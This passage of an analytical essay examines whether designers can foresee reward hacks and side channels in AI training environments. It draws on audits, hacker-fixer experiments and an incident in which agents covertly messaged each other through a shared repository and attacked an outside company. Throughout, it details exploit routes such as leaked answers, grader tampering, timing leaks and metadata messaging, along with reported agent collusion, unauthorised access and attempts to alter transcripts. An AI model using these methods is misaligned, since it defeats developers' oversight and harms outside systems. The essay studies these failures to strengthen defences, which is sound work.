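The designer can do this calculation only because mood is already a node with an arrow to clicks. $\Theta$ ranges over possible relationships between listed variables, so no probability distribution over it can add an unlisted variable. A designer could add a node called "everything else", with an arrow from the decision and an arrow to the reward, but the criterion would always flag that node, so the designer wouldn't learn what to fix.

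### Links that an ordinary diagram can't show

Some missing links cannot be drawn in an ordinary causal influence diagram. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, called its mechanism, which represents how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a user's opinions, for example, determines how strongly posts change them. The mechanism of the decision is the policy. Arrows between mechanisms show which parts of the system would change if another part worked differently.

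Kenton and colleagues applied this to the redesigned recommender from the 2021 paper, which earns reward for predicted clicks. Under the path criterion, it had no incentive to control opinions. Suppose the developer trained the click predictor on past user data. If users' opinions had reacted differently to posts, the data would have been different, and so would the predictor, the reward and the trained policy. So there is a path from the mechanism of opinions to the policy, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as the system influencing users in a goal-directed way. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not this path exists.

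They conclude that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". This carries some weight, since Everitt is an author of both papers. They propose trusting the analysis only when no mechanism other than a decision's has an incoming arrow. In practice, the designer must also ask how each component came to work as it does, especially whether anyone fitted it to data that the system could affect.

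Another of their examples is an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions on the advice of another. A diagram that treats only the advising component as an agent hides the incentives to influence the environment and the reward, much as the incentive disappeared for Carey's Q-learner when the analyst drew only part of the system as the agent. A coarser diagram that merges the two components shows these incentives. As with latent projection, a designer can leave out internal details without error if the remaining arrows still account for their effects.

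### How many diagrams are there?

Checking one diagram for instrumental control incentives takes very little computation. A program marks every variable it can reach from the decision by following arrows forwards, then every variable it can reach from the reward by following arrows backwards. The criterion flags the variables that were marked both times. The work grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows, and a diagram with ten nodes has at most 45 arrows.

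The number of possible diagrams grows far faster. If $a_n$ is the number of ways to draw arrows among $n$ labelled nodes without forming a loop, then $a_0 = 1$ and

$$a_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{n}{k} 2^{k(n-k)} a_{n-k}.$$

Each term chooses $k$ nodes that have no incoming arrows. Each of these may or may not point to each of the other $n-k$ nodes, which gives the power of 2. The alternating signs correct for counting some graphs more than once. The formula gives 25 graphs for three nodes, 29,281 for five and about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ for ten. At a million graphs per second, a program would take a thirtieth of a second to go through all the five-node graphs and about 130,000 years to go through the ten-node graphs.

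A designer who knows the order of events can discard most of these diagrams. With ten nodes in a fixed order, each of the 45 pairs either has an arrow or doesn't, which leaves $2^{45}$ diagrams. Checking them all at the same speed would take about 13 months.

To check for instrumental control incentives, the designer can put the arrows from all the candidate graphs into one graph and search it once, instead of checking each candidate separately as Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019. If the combined graph has no path through a variable, none of the candidates has one. This holds even if an arrow points in different directions in different candidates and the combined graph contains a loop. The search may flag a variable that wouldn't be flagged in any single candidate, because a path can mix arrows from different candidates. The shortcut doesn't work for response incentives, because an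 extra arrow can hide such an incentive.

Neither the full enumeration nor the combined graph helps if the real environment has an eleventh variable whose effects appear in none of the diagrams.

### Finding arrows by experiment

Causal discovery is the study of how to infer a causal graph from data or experiments. Observation alone often can't show which way an arrow points. In one test from *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), two simulated agents in a corridor always step left or right together, and one of them is imitating the other. Observing them gives no evidence about which one leads, so an experimenter has to move one agent and see whether the other follows.

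Kenton and colleagues describe a simple procedure that uses such interventions. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. Repeating this for every pair and every combination of values gives the correct graph of the listed variables. Ten variables with two values each require up to 5,120 experimental conditions, because each variable's response must be checked under all 512 combinations of the other nine. Each condition must also be run many times, because responses vary by chance. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist but usually require stronger assumptions.

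This approach suits software environments. Before any training, a developer could run scripted commands in a sandbox, changing one file at a time to see whether the grade changes. It works much less well for people, because nobody can set a user's trust or mood to a chosen value while holding everything else about the user fixed. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and change. This advice makes the arrows more trustworthy but may exclude the variables the designer most needs.

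The paper's algorithms also need a list of variables to start from. The paper gives advice on choosing the list but no procedure for completing it. It mostly leaves the question of how to remove variables from diagrams with agents to future work, so the results on latent projection come from work on ordinary causal models.

Language models might help suggest variables. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents retrieve background knowledge and help users state their assumptions and choose methods, while established algorithms draw the graph. It argues that agents should assist these algorithms and not supply causal conclusions themselves. For incentive analysis, a suggested variable is useful even if the model can't justify any arrows to or from it, because the designer can add it to the diagram with every arrow that nobody has ruled out.

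### Searching for something unknown

A theory of decision-making under unawareness partly answers how reassured a designer should be after repeatedly looking for missing variables and finding none. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies a decision-maker who knows that there may be useful actions she hasn't thought of. Besides her known actions, she has an action called "explore", which may reveal a new one. The chance that attempt $t$ reveals a new action, given that all earlier attempts failed and $j$ actions remain to be found, is $D(j,t)$.

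Their theory is about finding actions, not nodes in a diagram. But they also suggest thinking of a robot's designer as unaware of what the robot can do, and a channel that nobody has listed is something the agent can do that its designer doesn't know about. The calculation for one missing item is the same. After $t$ failed searches, the probability of having missed it is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - D(1,i)\bigr).$$

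The result depends on how quickly the searches become less productive. The table compares a constant 5% chance of success with two that decline.

| Failed searches | Constant 5% | $1/(t+1)$ | $1/(t+1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 99 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 999 | almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

The last column is Halpern and colleagues' own example. The decision-maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would bring, but the probability that she has not found it never falls below one half, however long she searches.

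Halpern and colleagues proved that if the sum of the searches' success probabilities, $D(1,1) + D(1,2) + \dots$, is finite and no single search is certain to succeed, then no method can guarantee near-optimal play in every environment consistent with what the decision-maker knows. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm eventually finds what it needs. It explores until the running total of these probabilities passes a threshold. For a single missing item and a 1% risk of missing it, a total of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ is enough, which takes 93 searches that each have a 5% chance of success.

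A constant chance is realistic when someone tests possibilities at random from a finite, known set. A developer testing file permissions in a sandbox is in roughly this position, and can even try them all. A team brainstorming how users might react to a chatbot is probably not, because its best ideas come first and nobody knows how many remain. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, a decision-maker who knows an upper limit on the number of actions can learn to do nearly as well as possible, while one who doesn't may end up with a tiny fraction of the available reward.

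If a developer reports that a hundred searches found no missing channel, readers also need to know how likely each search was to find one if it existed. The developer could estimate this by planting known flaws and counting how many the searchers catch, assuming that real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones. The agent may still find a channel that the searchers missed, because over thousands of rollouts it may try things that no one on the team would have thought of.

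## Can designers list in advance what an agent could exploit?

Designers can list many of the ways an agent could exploit an environment, but not all of them. General Reasoning, which trained Avalon-M1-Mini, and Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, both searched their environments for flaws before training but still found reward hacking once training had begun. Other researchers have attacked published tasks to see how many an AI agent could pass without doing the work.

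### What the audits before launch missed

Avalon-M1-Mini's environments contained about 2.2 million tasks, far too many for anyone to read. General Reasoning audited environments before launch, added some later, and kept auditing throughout the run. Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues analysed the records of 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts for signs of exploitation, such as attempts to read the grader's files or a large cluster of rollouts with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the output of the three best-scoring rollouts in each environment and checked what it actually did.

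Over the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories that define the environments. Many of the fixes dealt with ordinary faults such as crashes, so the total isn't a count of exploits. The table shows how many repositories needed each type of fix. One repository can appear in several rows.

| Kind | Problem | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hack | The environment shows the agent reference answers | 60 |
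| Reward hack | A constant or trivial answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| Reward hack | An existing program does work the agent should do itself | 15 |
| Reward hack | The agent can recover a solution from files, project history or the network | 14 |
| Reward hack | The reward rule pays for the wrong thing | 11 |
| Reward hack | The agent's program stores the answers to public tests | 2 |
| Ordinary fault | Crashes, limits or server failures end a rollout | 49 |
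| Ordinary fault | The environment grades repeat submissions again | 48 |
| Ordinary fault | The grading is wrong or the task is broken | 34 |
| Ordinary fault | Agents interfere with one another's files or grading | 24 |
| Ordinary fault | An ungraded input ends the rollout | 24 |
| Ordinary fault | Checks block honest work or hide its result | 23 |
| Ordinary fault | A language model used as grader fails | 11 |
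| Ordinary fault | The task list is faulty | 3 |

Ordinary faults also distort training, for example when a failed grader gives a correct solution a score of zero.

The most common exploitable flaw was that the environment gave the agent some form of the reference answer, usually in the feedback on a submission, in an error message or in extra data attached to a tool's output. The figure of 60 counts environments with such a leak, whether or not agents used it.

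Some of these flaws match arrows missing from an incomplete causal influence diagram. One task asked the agents to write a server from scratch in a particular programming language, and they submitted a program that started a server written in another language. The designers had set up a barrier inside the sandbox to prevent this, but it never switched on. A diagram based on the design would have left out that route because the designers believed they had blocked it.

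Other flaws involve no missing arrow. In a task about building a graphics driver, the expected result in 93% of the visible test cases of one type was for the driver to report a failure. The three highest-scoring rollouts earned about 80% of their score by reporting failure every time. They scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. A designer could have drawn this environment correctly, with arrows from the agent's code to the test results and from the results to the reward. The flaw was in how the grader turned results into a score, which the arrows don't show, so even a complete list of channels would not have included this exploit.

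Zarov and colleagues concluded that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many types of flaw were first found in rollouts rather than in code review. Their numbers support this for the flaws that remained after launch. But they exclude flaws that earlier audits had caught, so we can't use them to work out what share of all flaws those audits missed.

### When a repair moves the hack elsewhere

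Many coding environments reuse bugs that a real software project has already fixed. The sandbox may still contain the fix in the project's version history, where an agent can copy it. Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from OpenSWE, one such environment. In an audit after that change, the agent had instead downloaded the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 rollouts. The average reward was 0.58 in those rollouts and 0.05 in the rest. Downloading may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. Even so, training would strongly reinforce any behaviour associated with a reward more than ten times as high.

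Turning off the network wasn't always possible, because some environments download software during setup. Blocking one address was not enough, because the same fix could also be available from package registries and from copies of the project under other names.

A second case shows that a designer can list an exploit, defend against it and still miss a variant. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The designers knew that an agent might store the right outputs for the public test programs, so they also graded it on altered copies with different names and spacing. One agent stored the outputs in a table that ignored names and spacing, which matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247. The best legitimate compiler scored 289.

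Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in a more controlled setting in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. One AI agent attacked a grader, another repaired it, and the first then attacked the repaired version. In a bug-fixing task, the attacker first replaced the real tests with its own. After successive repairs, it tampered with the tool that compared answers, then with that tool's replacement, and later made up answers for known test cases, skipped tests and ended the testing early.

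Zeng and colleagues compared this process with a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks collected in advance. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then read each grader's code and attacked it. Across 102 tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in 83.3% of attempts against the graders repaired once and 63.1% against those repaired over repeated rounds. An attacker may have no reason to look for a second exploit while the first still works, so a list made all at once tends to miss some exploits.

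### Searching until nothing turns up

Xiaomi searched for exploits in repeated rounds. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the company's technical report, describes how its engineers first cleaned their coding environments by removing leftover build files and later versions of each project, and by cutting the containers off from the network. They then used a "hack agent", an AI agent that looked for exploits by trying routes known from earlier experiments and searching for new ones. It found many that Xiaomi had never seen in training and that the cleaning had missed. The engineers closed these and ran the agent again. Further runs repeatedly exposed more, and the engineers stopped only when the agent could find no working exploit in any of the environments.

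Confirmed reward hacking still occurred in the training run that followed, though always in under 2% of rollouts. Each step used 25,088 rollouts, so 2% would be about 500 rollouts per step. The environments therefore still contained exploits, even though the hack agent's final result was clean.

The 2% figure includes only the hacking that Xiaomi's auditing confirmed, so it can't show how much took place in total. During training, the grader checked rollouts for evidence that an agent had relied on an external or leaked answer, so it might not have counted a wrong repair that passed weak tests. The grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, so training discouraged the hacks it could detect. Hacks it missed kept their reward and could have become more common without changing the reported share.

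The figure also doesn't show how well the search for exploits worked, because two other measures might explain the low share. Xiaomi had trained the model on corrected examples of the model's own earlier hacking, and it told agents not to look up existing solutions. Isolating the effect of the search would take a comparison run without the hack agent.

Zarov and colleagues used a public MiMo coding environment in their own run and found the solution still inside the sandbox in 519 of its 2,698 tasks. The hack agent may not have screened this set of tasks. If it did, it missed one of the better-known types of leak in about a fifth of them.

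IQuest Research, another developer, also relies on rollouts to find exploits. According to *IQuest-Q1* (2026), it cleans its environments before collecting any rollouts, then writes more blocking rules based on the hacks it observes.

### The number of flaws depends on the attacker

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. In a terminal task, an agent does a job such as setting up a server by typing commands. The researchers told three leading AI models to pass each task's grader without doing the job, and did not let them see the grader's code. The models managed this on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model reviewed the 4,848 passing attempts and classified about 75% as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The researchers checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack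 by hand and found no false alarms.

Other papers give different totals for what appears to be the same audit. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which had released the data two months earlier, counted 331 hackable environments. Zeng and colleagues later reported 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. All three papers share authors and report the same 3,632 hacking attempts, so they aren't independent estimates. The rise from 323 to 409 comes entirely from the Terminal-Bench family of benchmarks, whose count rose from 85 to 171. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The count for SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, stayed at 238. Given these differences, saying that the attackers could hack between a sixth and a little over a fifth of the tasks is safer than relying on either percentage.

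Changing the attacker can affect the result much more than changing the counting method. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had two models attack the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He called a task hackable if its tests accepted a repair that behaved differently from the official one when he ran both. Claude Sonnet 4 found 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 in each of three runs, an average of 57.8%. Together, the three runs found 35 different tasks, so repeating the search exposed more.

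Rajan showed his attackers part of the official repair, an advantage that a policy in training normally lacks. Without that part, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. Some of the differing repairs may also have been acceptable. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report described, the rates for attackers shown part of the official repair are 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. On either measure, the newer model found more than twice as many flawed tasks.

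Careful manual repair does not remove the problem either. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan could still hack 23 of a sample of 100 tasks from the new version. Some newer benchmarks were much harder to hack. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, he could hack only 2 of 62 tasks, and only when the attacker had read the tests.

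Rajan also set an AI agent to attack the graders of a set of scientific tasks, with up to an hour for each attempt. The agent failed on all 61 tasks that finished. He then corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks in known ways and submitted them. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including four that the agent had attacked without success. A search that finds nothing may therefore have used the wrong method, which limits how much weight a developer can give it.

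Flaws like these affect real training data. Rajan examined 873 rollouts from a public collection that its creators had used to train a coding agent. They had kept each rollout because its code passed the tests, but a language-model reviewer judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong repairs.

### Can automated search keep up with the policy?

One reason for optimism is that the auditors are now AI agents too, so their searches should improve along with the models they audit. An auditor also has an advantage over the policy because it can read the grader's code and spend all its effort on finding exploits. Zhong and colleagues describe an exploit in a task about writing fast programs for graphics chips. Attackers found it twice when they could read the grader, but never in 49 attempts without that access.

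Automated repair can also work well. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that three rounds of attack and repair brought the hack rate close to zero on benchmarks with a good initial design. Zhong and colleagues used a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, to defend against a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, whose graphics-chip tasks share one grader, the stronger model's attack success rate fell from 76% to zero. On 77 terminal tasks with more varied graders, it fell from 39% to 17%.

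Zeng and colleagues tracked this kind of progress round by round, using the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna to make the repairs. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded on the 102 terminal tasks.

| State of the graders | Attacker cannot read the grader | Attacker can read the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% |
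| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The column for the attacker that could read the grader shows that many flaws remained after five rounds and that the later rounds were still removing some. The column for the attacker that couldn't read it would suggest that the search was almost finished by then, since ten more rounds lowered the rate by only one percentage point. A policy in training usually can't read the grader either, but it has more information than a one-time attacker because its behaviour adapts to the rewards from thousands of earlier attempts.

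On a pessimistic reading, the policy will search harder than any auditor. In Zhong and colleagues' procedure, the attacker gets at most 30 attempts per task, with up to three in each of ten rounds. If an exploit works across many tasks and an agent finds it once in a thousand attempts, 30 attempts would have about a 3% chance of finding it. A single MiMo training step, with its 25,088 rollouts, would be expected to find it about 25 times, and training would then make it more likely in the next step. This comparison overstates the policy's advantage, since an auditor who can read the grader may need far fewer attempts, but it shows why rare exploits can survive an audit.

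Short audits can also miss exploits that models use only after repeated attempts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games and let models play ten games in a row while remembering the earlier ones. Three of the five models they studied used the exploit in a word-guessing game, often only after several games. Models that used it once almost always did so again. In most cases, hacking also became more common as the games got harder. An audit that tries each task once, or uses easy versions, will therefore tend to underestimate hacking. Because Roth and colleagues planted the exploits, their results don't measure how often models find flaws that nobody has listed.

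Even when an auditor finds a flaw, repairing it can be difficult. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model wrongly rejected the official solution. In one run, a model acting as judge classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Zhong and colleagues' repairs to terminal tasks lowered the pass rate for honest attempts from 76% to 65%. Zeng and colleagues largely avoided this by checking every repair against known honest solutions and a fresh attempt at the task. Some flaws can't be repaired in the grader at all. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that requires an agent to erase a file securely, where the result looks the same inside the container as an ordinary deletion.

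Rajan's comparison shows that better models make better auditors, as the optimists claim. It also implies that when an older attacker finds no exploits, this is only weak evidence that a newer policy won't find any. In an account of its own security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance", even though it can use those models to help. Zhong and colleagues suggest using an attacker from the same generation as the policy and updating it regularly, since the two would probably find similar exploits. This would help a developer keep up during a training run, but an analysis that has to be complete before training can't use the most thorough search, because that search needs the policy's own rollouts.

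### Sandboxes are an easier case than the internet

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sandboxes. A developer can copy a sandbox, read every file in it, attack it thousands of times and reset it after each attempt. If designers can't list every exploit in a sandbox, they are less likely to manage it on the open internet.

A sandbox can also be more open than its designer thinks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a misconfiguration in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. These were evaluations, not training runs, but an incentive analysis of either would have gone wrong in the same way, because a diagram of the intended sandbox would have had no arrow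 from the agent's commands to outside computers.

Other information reaches the agent without passing through the environment. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents bet on historical cricket matches. They won 61.8% of their bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. This is what one would expect if the model remembered some of the results from pretraining, and no file permission or network rule could have prevented it from using those memories.

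A hack agent couldn't safely keep searching the open internet for exploits until it found no more, because its attacks would hit other people's computers. The developer couldn't reset those computers afterwards, and the sites would keep changing after the search ended.

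## Why are side channels hard to foresee?

A side channel is a causal route that exists in the real environment but is missing from the designer's model. Designers tend to miss routes that run through infrastructure they think of as background, such as a power supply or a software installer, or through components built for another purpose. They also tend to miss routes that matter only when many rollouts share a component, because testing one agent at a time won't reveal them.

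### A circuit that became a radio

An early example comes from experiments in evolving electronic circuits, described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). A computer program connected ten transistors in different ways through a board of switches, measured each circuit's output and bred new circuits from those that scored best. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Ten of the 20 runs produced one within 1% of that rate.

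Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the lab, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Layzell had found that oscillation was too unlikely to arise by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. The program took its 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, so a radio signal only had to stay steady for that long to score well.

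Other circuits depended on equipment that an engineer would leave out of a circuit diagram. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that this could not practically happen in a simulation. Experimenters have to program every way the environment can affect a sensor, and they include only those they think are relevant. A causal influence diagram has the same limit. Whoever drew it would have included the lab's computers only if they already suspected that the computers affected the score.

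### Other kinds of side channel

The radio depended on a physical effect. Software agents also have side channels through shared storage, error messages, metadata, timing, and their own memory of training.

Shared storage is any place where one agent can leave something for another to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an example in July 2026 while testing agents on a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent also left instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Sandboxes kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but all the agents could reach GitHub.

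Error messages leaked reference answers in some of Avalon-M1-Mini's training environments. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 also communicated through made-up page names that a server had saved and through labels on stored items. Such labels are metadata, which is information attached to other information, such as a file's name.

Timing can reveal information that a program doesn't report. Suppose a grader stops at the first failed test and returns only "pass" or "fail". An agent that can see how long the grading took can estimate how many tests it passed.

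A model's memory carries information from its training into every later environment, as may have happened with the agents that bet on historical cricket matches.

### The package repository at OpenAI

The OpenAI incident is a useful test of whether a designer could have foreseen a side channel, because the designers had a simple model in which the agents were meant to be isolated from one another.

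The agents were attempting *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known vulnerability in real software into a working attack. They installed software in their sandboxes through Artifactory, a package repository, which stores ready-made software components. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran its own copy of Artifactory partly so that agents would not have to contact public repositories directly. The side channel therefore ran through a system that OpenAI had installed partly to limit internet access.

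METR found that the approximately 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the repository between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never joined the message board.

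If A and B are two of these agents, the table compares the diagram that isolation implies with the real one.

| Arrow | Isolated agents | Real environment |
|---|---|---|
| A's commands → A's answer → A's score | Yes | Yes |
| B's commands → B's answer → B's score | Yes | Yes |
| Repository's contents → what A and B observe | Yes | Yes |
| A's commands → repository's contents | No | Yes |
| B's commands → repository's contents | No | Yes |
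| A's and B's commands → computers outside OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Computers outside OpenAI → what A and B observe | No | Yes |

To serve as a message board, the repository needed only arrows from the agents' commands to its contents. The design already included an arrow in the other direction, because agents had to be able to install software. These arrows create a path from A's commands through the repository to B, and from B's reply back through the repository to A's answer and score. Under the path criterion, A may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the repository's contents and on B's commands. A test with A alone would have given little sign of this incentive, because no other agent would have replied.

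The permissions agents needed to install software also let them leave messages. As METR understands it, the makers of Artifactory did not specifically design it to keep different users' activity apart.

### What OpenAI had seen before the July runs

The agents had been using the repository in this way for about two months before the attack. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
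|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the repository, the earliest case OpenAI knows of |
| 12 May | During training, an agent that cannot reach a file it needs leaves a note asking other agents for it |
| 13 May | Other agents find notes like this and add their own |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the repository, and around this time an internal team sees an agent using the message board |
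| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run that is using the repository as a message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents makes the repository unavailable, and OpenAI rebuilds it and removes the login details that agents shared |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board by a different method |

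By late June, someone at OpenAI knew about the message board. An analyst with access to the company's records could have added the missing arrows before the July runs. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or realise why the communication mattered. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that agents had used to gain administrator access, but left some ways for an agent to change what other agents would see in the repository.

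### Did training reward the use of side channels?

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of agents from earlier training runs. It reported that, in rare cases, agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels even when they did not have the official tool for working together, and that training had reinforced this. During one run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

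Agents also learned to probe their environments when the expected tools were missing. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a positive reward.

OpenAI believes the improvised communication generalised from training in which it helped to work with other agents through the official tool. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026), a news story about the technical report, quotes the company as saying it trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities.

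This evidence comes from OpenAI alone, since METR's investigation did not cover training. The rising rates also don't show how much of the increase came from rewarding side channels, because the model may have become better at finding them as its general abilities improved. A comparison run in which improvised communication never earned reward would help separate the two explanations.

Agents running on the research model created the new message board on 8 July. That model's training had overlapped with the first board, and rebuilding the repository had erased the old messages but not the effects of that training. If the model did carry something over, it was probably a habit of looking for such channels, not a memory of the board. In the reasoning that METR quotes, the agents express great surprise at finding other agents. The agent that started the main board noticed traces of other agents'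 activity, then realised that it could ask them for help.

### Could an incentive analysis have flagged the danger?

The message board was valuable to the agents because some tasks were impossible, the agents still had a score to earn, and they shared writable storage.

On an impossible task, looking for a way to cheat can be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose honest work succeeds with probability $p$ and looking for a way to cheat succeeds with probability $q$. If there is no penalty for cheating, an agent that can try only one earns more on average by trying to cheat whenever $q > p$. On a task that honest work solves half the time, cheating has to succeed more than half the time to be worthwhile. On an impossible task, $p = 0$, so any chance of success is enough.

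METR reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, though some of these may be very hard rather than impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

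In AISI's tests, a faulty prompt sometimes led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the rule-breaking.

An analyst could have found the score and the shared repository in the design. The impossible tasks would have been harder to identify, although the training tasks in May had already shown what agents did when they couldn't reach a file they needed. The analyst would also have had to include the repository's contents as a variable that agents might change. An analyst who drew every arrow that nobody could rule out would have done this, and the path criterion would then have flagged the repository.

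Using the criterion, the analyst would have flagged other shared services too, and could not have predicted 70,000 messages or an attack on another company. But choosing a remedy wouldn't have required those predictions. Giving each agent its own read-only copy of the repository would have stopped agents from passing messages through it, whatever method they used to write them. OpenAI eventually removed the repository from its research sandboxes.

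Even an accurate diagram would have missed one of the agents' main motives. Within hours of starting the board, the agents found a general way to produce answers the grader would accept. METR understands that they could have earned a perfect score just by submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the grader would also check their transcripts for cheating, which OpenAI's version did not do. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on their search for solutions.

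An accurate diagram would have had no arrow from an agent's transcript to its score, so the path criterion would have ruled out an incentive to alter the transcript. Yet at least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in altering it. To predict this, the analyst would have needed a diagram of what the agents believed about the grader.

### An isolation failure or an endless list?

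Many security engineers would recognise the problem with the repository. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it "a classic security isolation/segregation failure", because every agent could reach one shared component that had network access. He points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume someone will eventually break out, so they add further defences and monitoring. California's attorney general similarly alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

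Better monitoring might also have stopped the attack, even if no one had foreseen the channel. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says a lack of monitoring was the common failure in several recent incidents. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

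Evidence also suggests that a list of side channels would never be complete. After OpenAI rebuilt the repository, agents found other ways to communicate through it. METR found that the agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. They reached the internet by using previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Even a complete list would soon go out of date because, as OpenAI notes, seemingly unrelated changes to a system can combine to open a new gap.

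The two readings are compatible. A reviewer could probably have listed every component that the agents were meant to share, including the repository, but listing every way to pass a message through the repository, or to break into it, would have been much harder. A developer can avoid the second task by removing a shared component or giving each agent a separate copy. This is not always possible when agents need the internet. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it could not have given each of them a separate copy of GitHub and its users.

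## What changes when the environment contains people and other agents?

When a system's reward comes from people's approval or clicks, everything useful it does affects the reward through a person. The path criterion therefore flags that person in every such system, whether the system is good or bad. The analyst has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, because this can't be determined from the diagram. Other AI agents cause a different problem, because their policies may change in response to the system's policy, and some agents can add new agents to the environment.

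### Why the path criterion always flags people

Suppose a language model writes summaries and a person rates them. The person reads each summary before rating it, so the causal diagram has one arrow from the summary to what the person thinks and another from there to the rating. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the model may have an instrumental control incentive on the person's preferences, even if it writes only one summary for them. The model can earn a good rating by influencing what the person thinks, either with an accurate summary or with a credible one that misses the key points.

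Better oversight doesn't remove the path. If a second AI system advises the rater, or interpretability tools show the rater what is happening inside the model, Ward and colleagues still find an incentive to influence the rater, plus a new one to influence the source of the advice. The model would gain by fooling the adviser or by making its own internal workings look harmless. Such help may still make deception much harder, but the criterion can't measure that.

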